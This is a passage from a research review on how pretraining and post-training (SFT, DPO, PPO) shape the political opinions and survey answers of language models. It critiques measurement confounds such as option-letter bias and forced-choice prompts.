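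| Aged 65 or over minus 18–29 | −0.025 → −0.031 | −0.002 → −0.017 | −0.024 → −0.030 | −0.029 → −0.031 |

The shift in OpenAI's models remains when the answer options are shuffled. Text-davinci-003 is closer to liberals, the well-off and the highly educated in both orders, and the gaps are slightly larger after shuffling, so a preference for particular letters is unlikely to explain the shift. The shift in AI21's pair disappears after shuffling. The tuned model had moved from the conservative side to the liberal side in Pew's order, but with shuffled options it is closer to the very conservative group, and by a wider margin than its base model. Tuning also seemed to narrow the education gap, but after shuffling the gap is identical in the two models. The AI21 comparison was the better matched of the two, so the 2023 evidence for a general effect of post-training is weaker than the unshuffled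 scores suggest.

The concentration of text-davinci-003's answers also makes the groups harder to compare. In the policy example above, a model that always gives the majority answer scores 0.55 with the evenly split group and 0.80 with the other, while a model that answers 50–50 scores higher with the evenly split group. If the groups share a majority view, post-training could therefore reverse their order just by concentrating the answers. This may explain some of the reversal on income and education, because the poorest group has the most even answers. It would also fit the narrower age gap in text-davinci-003.

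It explains the political gap less well, because text-davinci-003 still matched liberals and moderates well when compared with sharpened human answers, where differences in evenness between the groups no longer mattered. The liberal shift in OpenAI's model is therefore the best supported part of the 2023 result.

### Human survey effects in base and chat models

People's answers also depend on how a survey presents its questions, so models might pick up some of this human sensitivity from text. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models for known effects of this kind, including the base and chat versions of Llama 2 at three sizes. They wrote altered versions of Pew questions, drew 50 answers to each version, and measured how far the answers shifted in the direction expected of people.

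The first effect is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a suggestion. The altered question might begin "Wouldn't you agree that…", with "yes" as option A. The second is response order, where people who read a list favour the options near the top. The third is the allow/forbid asymmetry, where people are more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden. Positive numbers in the table are changes in the same direction as the human bias, and they appear to be in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

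| Effect | 7B base | 7B chat | 13B base | 13B chat | 70B base | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | 1.9* | 1.1 | −11.9* | 1.9 | 7.3* | 11.1* |
| Response order | 24.9* | −9.8* | 45.8* | −9.3* | 5.1* | −0.5 |
| Allow/forbid | −60.4* | −7.1 | −55.1* | −7.3 | −42.2* | 4.0 |

Tjuatja and colleagues conclude that no model behaves like people across all the effects they tested, and that models trained with RLHF react less to the altered questions than base models do. The second conclusion depends heavily on the allow/forbid questions, where base models shifted strongly in the opposite direction from people. For these questions, the measure is the share of B answers to the original minus the share of A answers to the altered version. A model that chose A 75% of the time in both versions would score 25 − 75, or −50, without reacting to the wording. The large values for base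 models may therefore mostly reflect a preference for answering A. Some of the 40 question pairs also differ in more than the verb. In one, the original asks about advertisers using facial recognition, and the altered version asks about employers.

The response-order figures are also hard to interpret. The published formula compares the last option in the reversed question with the first option in the original. Depending on how one reads the letters, these are either two different answers or the same answer compared in an order where a human preference for the top of the list would give a negative number.

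The acquiescence result is the least confounded of the three, because the measure counts option A in both versions of a question, so a constant preference for A cancels out. It shows no consistent difference between base and chat models. The 13B base model shifted away from agreement, and the 70B chat model had the largest shift toward it, which is the human direction.

The researchers also introduced typing errors and scrambled letters, which hardly affect people's answers. In 23 of the 29 comparisons with significant effects, the effect was larger for the chat model than for the base model. The chat models' weaker reaction to leading questions therefore doesn't show that post-training makes survey answers more stable in general.

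### Option letters, written answers and forced choice

All these results come from option letters, which can disagree with an assistant's written answer. Wang and colleagues also tested which of the two changes less when the options are reordered. They gave six chat models each question with the options in ten different orders and calculated the entropy of the ten choices, where lower values mean more consistent answers. Under the loosest instruction, the entropy for Llama2-7b-Chat was 1.19 when they took the choice from the letter probabilities and 0.41 when they classified the written answer. For the 70B version, the values were 0.62 and 0.43. The written answers were more consistent in every model except Mixtral.

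Refusals probably account for part of this. Llama2-7b-Chat refused up to about half the questions, and a refusal counts as the same answer in any order. But *Look at the Text* also found that written answers were more robust to changes in the prompt wherever the two measures disagreed. Some of the order effects in post-trained models may therefore not appear in the answers users read. Neither study included base models, so it is unclear whether their written continuations would also be more stable than their letter choices.

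Forced choice also distorts survey results. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Of 12 earlier papers that gave the quiz to language models, 10 had used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers. When the researchers left out that instruction, none of the ten assistants they tested gave a valid answer to every statement. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the highest rate was 75.8%, from an early Mistral model. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95% stressed that the model could not express an opinion, 63% argued both sides, and only 6% declined outright.

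Under a forced-choice instruction, small changes in wording changed the results a lot. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) on the quiz's economic and social axes when asked how it "perceives" the statements, and (−3.2, −4.4) when asked to "state" its opinion. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same map in 2020. Across ten near-identical wordings, GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 14.

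The researchers then asked the same two models to write a blog post or opinion piece that took a clear stance, and had GPT-4 classify the text. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the usual answer changed from agreement in the multiple-choice format to disagreement in the written piece. No statement changed in the other direction. The multiple-choice agreement looks more like acquiescence than a preference for the first option, which was "strongly disagree". Most of the changes on economic statements were towards the right, so a forced-choice quiz can make a model appear further left than its essays do. The stance in the essays also varied with the template, and 13 statements for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral drew both agreement and disagreement.

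Researchers still use the quiz. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent and tractable basis for comparing many models, and cites earlier work that found the same direction of bias across different political tests. Röttger and colleagues also found that both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map under every wording. These findings support conclusions about the direction of bias. They do not support conclusions about exact positions or about the small differences between models that a comparison of a base model with its assistant often depends on. Röttger and colleagues did not test base models, so it is also uncertain how unstable those models' answers are by comparison.

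### The task around the question

More recent studies often replace rating scales with a choice between two options, showing each pair in both orders. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O’Flynn and colleagues, 2026) used this method with five post-trained models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models compared 15 countries, two at a time, on six traits such as "vibes" and life expectancy. They answered either with no further context or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

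Even in these newer models, only about 80% of trials gave the same choice in both orders. The researchers used only those trials to test whether the task context changed the country preferences, which removes most of the effect of position. They compared every pair of contexts for each model and trait, and 37% of the 300 comparisons showed a significant difference, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15. On the four subjective traits, the average gap in rank between richer and poorer regions changed by 1.9 places out of 15 between contexts.

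The same study measured how models trade one outcome against another, such as lives saved in different regions. The broad ordering of outcomes held across contexts, but the exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. Paraphrasing and random sampling had much smaller effects. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a preference measured in one setting gives limited assurance about preferences in another. A bare survey question is one such setting, and few users ask an assistant questions in that form. The study tested no base models, so it does not show whether post-training makes preferences depend more or less on the task.

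### What a sound comparison needs

The first requirement is to counterbalance the options by showing both models each question in several orders. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four orders are enough to put every option under every letter once, if each new order moves the first option to the end. Using only the original order and its reverse looks more natural for a scale, but it does not remove a bias toward A. A model that always chose A would give half its answers to each extreme of the scale and none to the middle. The variation between orders is also worth reporting, because a model that always chooses A would have the same average across the four orders as one that spreads its answers evenly over the options.

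Researchers should also report how much probability each model puts on the valid options, set the minimum acceptable probability in advance, and test both models in plain text and in the chat template. Changing the prompt within one format can also change the scores. On a subset of 500 questions, Santurkar and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to read the question carefully and select one option. Davinci's score rose from 0.796 to 0.837 for people under 30, and from 0.771 to 0.819 for people over 65. Both increases are larger than any of davinci's gaps in the table above.

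Researchers should collect written answers as well as option letters, at least for a sample of questions. The prompts for written answers should not force the model to choose an option. The categories used to classify these answers must include refusing, arguing both sides and going off topic, and people should check some of the classifications. Röttger and colleagues recommend using prompts that match the intended use and limiting claims to that use. A base model has no ordinary users, so the nearest equivalent is probably to use several kinds of document in which an opinion would naturally appear.

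Finally, the analysis needs a uniform baseline for each group as well as for the whole population. If a model scores 0.02 higher with poor people than with rich people, and so does a uniform answerer, the model's score is no evidence that it resembles the poor. For post-trained models, a second baseline that always gives the most common human answer would show how much of a gap comes from concentration alone. Of the comparisons described so far, Grief-Albert and colleagues' comes closest to this standard, although they gave the two kinds of model different prompts.

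## Do base models lean politically, and do assistants inherit the leaning?

Political tests place most assistants' answers left of centre. Assistants may inherit this leaning from pretraining text, in which case their base models should already show it, or post-training may add it. The base models in the survey comparisons above scored near the centre, but scattered answers can produce the same score, so those comparisons cannot settle the question.

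### The first tests

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 24 assistants 11 political orientation tests, ten times each. On the Political Compass Test, whose two axes run from −10 to 10, they averaged −3.7 (left-wing) on the economic axis and −4.2 (libertarian) on the social axis. Most of the other tests also placed them on the left, but the Nolan Test classified most of them as centrist.

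More recent assistants score similarly. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro. About 96% fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, and none fell in either right-wing quarter. The word "libertarian" is misleading, because the models' scores on the social axis correlated with their cultural progressivism on another test but almost not at all with their answers about state authority. Closed commercial models, whose base versions are mostly unpublished, were more culturally progressive than open ones.

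Rozado also tested five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. To get usable answers, he added phrases such as "I select the answer:" after the question and had GPT-3.5 match each reply to one of the test's options. The base models scored close to the centre, and their results mostly resembled those of random answers. On average, 42% of their replies were invalid, compared with 11% for the assistants. The matching was also unreliable for the base models. When Rozado classified a sample of replies by hand, he agreed with GPT-3.5 on only 56% of the base models' replies, compared with 93% of the assistants'.

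Errors like these pull a score towards the centre. If a base model leaned as far left as the average assistant but 60% of its recorded answers were random, its expected economic score would be about −1.5 instead of −3.7. Rozado therefore calls the base results inconclusive. He also raises a third possibility, that pretraining leaves a leaning that shows only after fine-tuning teaches the model to answer coherently, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral.

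He did show that fine-tuning can create a leaning. He trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on 7.6 million tokens of left-leaning articles, book excerpts and synthetic answers, and another on 6.8 million tokens of right-leaning material. Each copy moved in the expected direction. This is a small amount of text by post-training standards, but GPT-3.5 was already an assistant, and ordinary post-training data are not deliberately partisan.

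In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues continued pretraining existing models on partisan text, and the models' political scores shifted modestly toward the leaning of that text. Next-token prediction can therefore change a model's political leaning without any assistant training. The small shifts don't show that pretraining has little influence, because the models had already learned from a far larger body of text.

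### Political content in the training data

The Olmo models' training data are public, so researchers can study political leaning more directly. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the data behind Olmo 3 7B and the pretraining corpora of two other base models, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B. They drew between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset and had two language models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They told the models to consider partisan vocabulary, agreement with party positions and what the document emphasized or left out. If one model labelled a document neutral and the other labelled it left- or right-leaning, they used the non-neutral label. If the models chose opposite sides, they used Gemma's label.

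| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3 SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3 DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

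The post-training data contain a smaller share of political documents than the pretraining data, but those documents are much more one-sided. The imbalance may be larger than measured, because the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles in a set of labelled news stories but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. Some of the imbalance in the SFT data may come from safety examples rather than arguments about policy, since one of the most common topics in the political documents in those data has keywords such as "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful".

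Ceron and colleagues then measured positions on eight policy issues. They used GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial model, to classify whether each document supported or opposed a policy. A dataset's score is (S − O)/(S + O), where S and O are the numbers of supporting and opposing documents. In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents support more environmental protection and 217 oppose it, so the score is 0.59. On restrictive migration policy, the counts are 234 and 280, so the score is −0.09. To score the models, they used 239 statements from European websites that match voters to parties. They reworded the statements, varied the instructions and collected 2,160 answers to each statement.

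All the datasets and all the Olmo 3 checkpoints, from the base model to the finished assistant, leaned the same way on each issue. They favoured the welfare state, international cooperation, environmental protection and civil rights, and opposed free-market economics, restrictive migration policy and spending cuts. The models had only a weak position on law and order.

The base models' positions were weaker and less consistent. Olmo 3's base model and Falcon had no statistically significant position on two of the eight issues. Pythia had none on four and leaned slightly towards restrictive migration policy. This difference is some evidence against the inheritance explanation, because Pythia probably saw the least assistant-style text of the three, while Olmo 3's midtraining data include a good deal of it. But Pythia also gave many invalid answers, which would make any leaning look weaker.

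The researchers report strong correlations between the positions of the models and those of their training data, including 0.92 between Olmo 3's base model and Dolma 3. They conclude that the match is largely in place after pretraining, but note that correlation does not show causation. A high correlation is easy to get with this set of issues, however. The left-wing position is to support four of the policies and oppose the other four. The published document counts imply that a model taking the left-wing side with equal strength on all eight would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb. Falcon, which was trained on RefinedWeb, has a correlation of 0.88. The correlations therefore confirm that models and corpora lean the same way, but add little evidence that a model learned its positions from its own corpus.

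*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) is less open to this problem because it covers 32 Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. The researchers asked eight models 30 times per case whether they agreed with the decision, and compared the answers with a survey of Americans. They also searched five pretraining corpora for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate how far each document supported the decision. The answers of two post-trained versions of the first OLMo had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with the views in Dolma, their base model's pretraining corpus, and no significant correlation with those of the public, Democrats or Republicans.

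This suggests one reason why an assistant can lean left and still match no human group's opinions well. Published arguments about a court case need not reflect what a random sample of adults thinks. But most of the other models, including GPT-4o, also correlated significantly with Dolma and two other corpora, which closely resemble one another, so the result is better evidence of a link to web text in general than to one model's training data. Llama 3 70B was also one of the eight models tested, so its leaning could have affected both sides of its comparison.

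Xu and colleagues did not test any base models, so they could not separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. They cite Feng and colleagues as evidence that post-training shifts are small, but Feng and colleagues measured shifts from further pretraining. Xu and colleagues also searched OLMo's post-training data and found relevant documents for only 15 cases in the SFT set and 10 in the preference set, too few to rule out an effect.

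### A test of country preferences

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested seven matched pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three from Western developers (Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4) and four from Chinese ones (Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Yi 1.5 and GLM 4). The models read short accounts of incidents between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and that country shoots it down. The models chose which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate prompt, which acted less justifiably.

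The researchers filled the accounts with all 28 pairs of eight countries and ran them in English, French and Chinese. They averaged over both orders of the countries and balanced which one started the incident. Their main analysis kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the preferred country usually changed when the question was reversed, as it should if the model is responding to the countries rather than to a letter.

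The scores are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. A score of 0 means the model is equally likely to side with either country. A score of +1 for China means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in its favour, and −1 means the same odds against it. In English, the base version of Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which is not significantly different from 0 and corresponds to a 46% chance of siding with China. The chat version scored +2.91, which corresponds to a chance of about 95%.

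The shift from the base model is 3.06, so the odds rose about 21-fold (e^3.06). The abstract's figure of 18-fold is e^2.91, which compares the chat model with even odds instead of with the base model.

Qwen is an extreme case even among the Chinese models:

| Model | Developer | Base | Chat | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu AI | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
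| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

The three Western models moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven shifts match the developer's side, if a Western model's move away from China counts as a match. A split at least this lopsided would occur by chance 12.5% of the time. A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives 3.2%, but much of that size comes from Qwen, the only model that ends up clearly in favour of China.

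The measurements also vary in quality. In English, Mistral's base model put only 0.04% of its probability on the letters A and B, its chat version put 9%, and Llama's chat version put 55%. Shapira and colleagues required at least 80% for economic games, a minimum that would exclude the Mistral and Llama pairs and leave Gemma as the only Western pair. GLM's base model already had strong country preferences, and Bladon and Bent suspect that its training included instruction data. For the chat versions of GLM and Yi, they had to supply the character that normally begins each model's answer. Without it, Yi appeared to have moved towards China.

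The effect of the prompt's language is less clear than the paper's subtitle suggests. Five of the seven chat models favoured China more in Chinese than in English, but the change was not significantly larger than in their base models. Mistral, a French model, scored −1.46 towards France in English and +0.45 in French. The paper describes this as the only positive score for France among the chat models, but its table shows positive scores for five others under French prompts, including a higher one for Gemma (+0.57). Mistral also put 60% of its probability on the two letters in French, so its English and French scores are not very comparable.

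Qwen's preference remained when the researchers reworded the question, and an instruction to be neutral reduced it but did not remove it. It was about as strong for border incidents and trade disputes as for more politically charged subjects such as sovereignty. Among invented countries, the chat model favoured "Zhaodong" most and "Bretherland" least, so it was responding at least partly to how the names sounded.

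But the preference for China nearly disappeared from Qwen's final choices when the model wrote one or two sentences of reasoning first. It then chose the letter B so often, whichever country B stood for, that its choices averaged +0.03 on a scale from −1 to +1. The probabilities at that point still favoured China, but by 0.84 log-odds, or about 2.3 to 1.

### Inherited direction or new preference?

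The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Ceron and colleagues ask mainly whether base and post-trained models lean in the same direction, so post-training appears to strengthen an existing leaning on domestic policy. Bladon and Bent emphasize that the base models are close to neutral, so it appears to create a new leaning on foreign affairs. But the six base models other than GLM in the country study all leaned slightly against China, with scores from −0.73 (odds of about 2 to 1 against China) to −0.15. Post-training moved Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Yi further in the same direction, much as it did Olmo 3 on domestic policy, although Mistral's base score means little. Only Qwen's and Baichuan's scores changed sign, and Baichuan's final score is not significantly different from 0.

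The evidence for a new political preference therefore comes mainly from Alibaba's Qwen. The other three Chinese companies produced assistants that were near neutral or slightly against China, so the developer's nationality alone does not explain the result. Something specific to Alibaba's post-training is a more likely cause, but the researchers cannot say what it was or whether the company intended it.

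The subject matter may also explain some of the difference. Web text contains plenty of argument about welfare and climate policy, from which a model can learn a political leaning, but probably much less about whether Indonesia or Canada would be right to shoot down the other's aircraft. It is impossible to say how much of the difference comes from the subject, because the two studies have no models in common and use different methods. Ceron and colleagues sampled answers to many rewordings, while Bladon and Bent mainly read the probabilities of two letters.

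The weakness of the base signal is a problem in both studies. Qwen's base model put 99.8% of its probability on the two letters, so it clearly followed the format. But its score near 0 could still come from a fixed preference for one letter, because averaging over both orders cancels that preference out. Its neutrality would be much more convincing if it blamed the right country in scenarios where one is plainly at fault and stayed near 0 elsewhere. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training may have made their test sensitive to a preference that was already present, which is Rozado's third possibility.

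One way around the problem is to measure base models on predicting text, the task they were trained for. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) uses perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words of a text. Across 420 language pairs, the lower a base model's perplexity on a party's texts, the better its instruction-tuned version translated them. The paper concludes that political fairness in translation comes from pretraining and that instruction tuning hardly affects it. This is good evidence that assistants inherit differences in how well they handle different parties' language, but weaker evidence about opinions, because a model can translate a manifesto well and still disagree with it when asked.

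Fine-tuning on neutral text can evidently change a model's political test scores, so a change after post-training doesn't mean that the new training data were political. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four models on political and neutral datasets for four tasks, such as summarization and question answering. They call the original models "base" models, but these were already assistants. Counting both axes of the test, scores changed significantly in 26 of 32 comparisons after training on neutral text and in 24 of 32 after training on political text. These counts don't show the direction of the changes, so they don't explain why assistants from so many developers end up on the left.

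For domestic policy, the most likely explanation is that pretraining gives models a weak left-wing lean and post-training makes it stronger and more consistent. The base models of Olmo 3 and Falcon 2 already lean left on most issues, and Olmo 3's post-training data are more one-sided than its pretraining data. However, the study includes the full sequence from base model to assistant for only one model family. Running the country scenarios on the same Olmo 3 checkpoints would show whether foreign affairs follow the same pattern, and Bladon and Bent recommend testing checkpoints from successive training stages.

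## Which stage of post-training moves a model's opinions?

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant shows how far post-training moved its answers, but not which stage moved them. For example, Alibaba's Qwen chat model favours China much more than its base model does, and either SFT or preference optimization could be responsible. To find out which stage is responsible, researchers test a model repeatedly during training, or train it themselves on data whose stances they know.

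### Following the answers through training

Bhatia and colleagues did both. They post-trained four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, and put their 550 open questions to the models at every saved checkpoint. The questions call for judgments instead of facts. One is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" They come from PRISM, a collection of prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for language models. GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. Averaging these probabilities over a topic's 50 questions gives three shares that add up to 1.

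The researchers summarize the changes with two measures. Drift magnitude is the change in the share v of a stance s between the start and end of a training stage:

M(s) = v_end(s) − v_start(s)

If the neutral share rises from 0.30 to 0.68, its drift magnitude is 0.38. Drift time is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before the share enters the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. A drift time of 0.09 means the share had nearly reached that value after 9% of the steps.

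The SFT data came from two public datasets, WildChat and Alpaca. The WildChat data consists of about 256,000 English conversations between real users and GPT-3.5. The Alpaca data consists of about 47,000 examples, mostly everyday tasks, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated both the tasks and the answers. The table gives the drift magnitudes for immigration.

| Base model | WildChat: support | neutral | oppose | Alpaca: support | neutral | oppose |
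|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | −0.12 | +0.38 | −0.26 | +0.15 | +0.01 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.12 | +0.36 | −0.24 | +0.13 | +0.01 | −0.15 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.22 | +0.36 | −0.14 | +0.01 | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.20 | +0.31 | −0.11 | +0.07 | −0.07 | 0.00 |

Fine-tuning on WildChat made every model more neutral on every topic, reducing both support and opposition. The largest change was on abortion, where the share of Llama 3 8B's responses that were neutral rose by 0.76. The true increase may be larger, because GPT-4o probably classified some of the base models' off-topic text as neutral. Fine-tuning on Alpaca mostly increased support, but this effect was smaller than WildChat's effect on neutrality.

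With WildChat, the drift time for the neutral share was 0.09 on all 11 topics in all four models. The researchers saved a checkpoint only about once every 9% of training, so this is the lowest value the measure could take. The change was therefore complete by the first checkpoint, after roughly 64,000 conversations, and possibly much earlier. This early shift fits the weak effect of RLHF that Durmus and colleagues reported.

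### Why ordinary instruction data carry opinions

SFT trains a model to imitate the sample answers, including any stance they take, even when the dataset wasn't collected to teach political views, as with WildChat and Alpaca. To estimate the stances in each dataset, Bhatia and colleagues retrieved the examples most similar in meaning to their test questions and had GPT-4o classify them. Of the retrieved examples, 62.8% were neutral in WildChat and 61.9% were supportive in Alpaca. Models trained on WildChat moved toward neutral stances, and those trained on Alpaca moved toward supportive ones.

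In both WildChat and Alpaca, the answers came from an earlier assistant, so SFT partly passes on that assistant's habits. After training on WildChat, Llama 3 3B answered a question about legal abortion as GPT-3.5 typically would, with a disclaimer that it had no personal opinions, followed by arguments for each side. When trained on Alpaca instead, it said that abortion should be completely legal and free.

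The researchers attribute the Alpaca result to a bias towards agreeable answers in synthetic data. That bias doesn't explain why support for the death penalty fell in all four models while support for abortion and for gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights rose. Text-davinci-003, the source of Alpaca's answers, was also the model whose survey answers most clearly resembled those of liberals in OpinionQA. Its answers may have passed on some of its political leaning as well as its agreeableness, although support for the death penalty fell by only 0.03 to 0.08.

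Fine-tuning on Alpaca changed the Qwen models' answers on immigration less than the Llama models', possibly because Qwen's base model already answers like an assistant. Its sample answer on immigration praises the "diverse cultures, skills, and perspectives" that immigrants bring, whereas Llama's base model answers the abortion question like someone on an internet forum.

Training data can shift a model's opinions even when it contains no explicit opinion questions. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B models to favour one group's survey answers, then used them as teachers for smaller models. The smaller models acquired the same preferences, although the teaching material contained only ordinary tasks. Terry fine-tuned an assistant on about 100 answers naming a favourite sports team. The teams were all from the American South in one version and all from coastal states in the other. Both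 versions' political ratings changed in similar ways, with no clear partisan direction. For example, both became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion. The training may simply have taught the model to state opinions, or it may have made the model less coherent, since some of its explanations were nonsense.

### When preference optimization changes little

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training their SFT models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two widely used preference datasets, with about 61,000 pairs of answers from each. They compared DPO with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard algorithm for RLHF, and with SimPO, a simpler variant of DPO that drops the reference model and minimizes:

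−log σ( (β/|y₁|) log π(y₁|x) − (β/|y₂|) log π(y₂|x) − γ )

Here |y₁| and |y₂| are the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers in tokens, so the method compares average log-probabilities per token. The constant γ is the margin by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's.

The researchers report minimal or no value drift from all three methods. This fits the abortion results for Llama 3 3B trained on WildChat, where SFT had raised the neutral share by 0.73 and preference optimization on UltraFeedback lowered it by only 0.05 to 0.13. On climate change, however, SFT had raised the neutral share by 0.25, and SimPO reversed almost all of that increase, lowering the share by 0.24. PPO lowered it by 0.18. In all nine combinations of method and topic they tabulate, neutral answers became less common and supportive ones more common.

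They attribute the generally small effect to a low value gap, meaning that the two answers in a standard pair usually take the same stance and differ in style or tone. If both answers support climate action, raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other does little to push the model for or against it. When they classified the pairs, the difference in stance was most often close to zero in both datasets.

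To test this explanation, they built 9,453 pairs with a wide gap. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote one supporting and one opposing answer to each prompt. One version of the dataset marked the supporting answer as preferred, and the other marked the opposing answer. The table shows how much the share of the preferred stance changed in Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat.

| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
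|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty, support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty, oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

DPO can therefore move a model's answers as far as SFT did, if the paired answers take different stances on the issue. The researchers conclude that DPO strongly amplifies stances that the SFT model already gives substantial probability, and shifts the model only partway towards others. The immigration figures are compatible with that conclusion, but the abortion figures are not, because a rise of 0.90 means the model opposed abortion in at most 10% of its answers before DPO and at least 90% afterwards.

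SimPO moved this model towards support on several topics, but never raised opposition by more than 0.04. PPO had little effect, which the researchers attribute to its penalty for drifting from the SFT model. The comparison is partly between training settings, because the researchers followed the recommended settings for each method and used a learning rate 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO. Their additional tests varied the drift penalty, β and γ, but not the learning rate.

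PPO's small effect also depends on which dataset was used for SFT. In models trained on Alpaca, PPO that rewarded opposing answers raised opposition on every topic, by between 0.16 and 0.54. The published tables give the same drift magnitudes for Qwen3 4B and Llama 3 3B in this test, so one set is probably a copying error. Either set would still contradict the general claim that PPO preserves what SFT established. PPO may have less effect after SFT on WildChat because it learns from answers the model itself produces. Models trained on WildChat rarely take a side on these topics, so there are few opposing answers to reward.

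Liu and colleagues tested whether later training can remove an opinion that SFT has established. They started from eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B trained on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican survey answers. The copies' agreement with the Democratic side ranged from 0 to 99%. A second round of SFT with a roughly even mixture brought every copy to about 50%. DPO with an even mixture left each copy's agreement close to its previous level, and DPO needed a clear majority of opposing examples to move an extreme copy to the middle.

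This difference follows from the two objectives. SFT on an even mixture raises the probability of both groups' answers, which pulls a one-sided model towards an even split. In DPO, half the pairs push towards one group and half towards the other, so they roughly cancel and the existing preference remains. Some starting models could not return to an even split under any mixture when their training included GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. If nearly all the samples choose the same option, their rewards hardly differ, which leaves little signal for training.

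### Predicting the change from the data

If post-training data determine a model's values, it should be possible to predict before training how those values will change. A 2026 experiment tried this, first measuring how the values of Olmo 3 7B Instruct changed between its training stages. The researchers used 43,960 requests, each requiring an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as goal orientation and trauma responsiveness. A language model judged which value each answer favoured, and the researchers used these judgments to rank all the values at each stage.

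The ranking changed most during SFT on instructions and during DPO, and very little in the final reinforcement learning stage, which rewarded only answers that a program could verify. SFT made the model more cautious, and DPO then reversed part of that change. Preference optimization clearly affected the model in a real open recipe, at least on this broader set of values, much of which concerns how readily a model helps with risky requests.

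To make the predictions, the researchers represented each training example as a direction, using the model's gradients, its activations or a separate text-embedding model. For DPO, the activation and embedding methods used the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. The researchers averaged the directions over a dataset and ranked the values by how closely they matched the average. The predicted rankings were generally better than chance. Activations worked better for DPO, and embeddings worked better for SFT. Using 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions to using all of it.

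The researchers nevertheless call their results somewhat inconclusive, because many of the values rise and fall with the model's tendency to refuse requests. A method that detects only whether refusals will become more common can therefore get much of the ranking right without identifying any particular value. Rewriting the test to avoid refusals weakened this link but did not remove it. The methods also predict which values will change most, but not by how much.

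In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the preferred answers are safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that DPO would make the model more cautious. The model instead became less cautious, because even the preferred answers were much less safe than those it would have given by itself. The effect of preference data therefore depends on the model's own starting answers as well as on the gap within each pair.

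### What reward models favour

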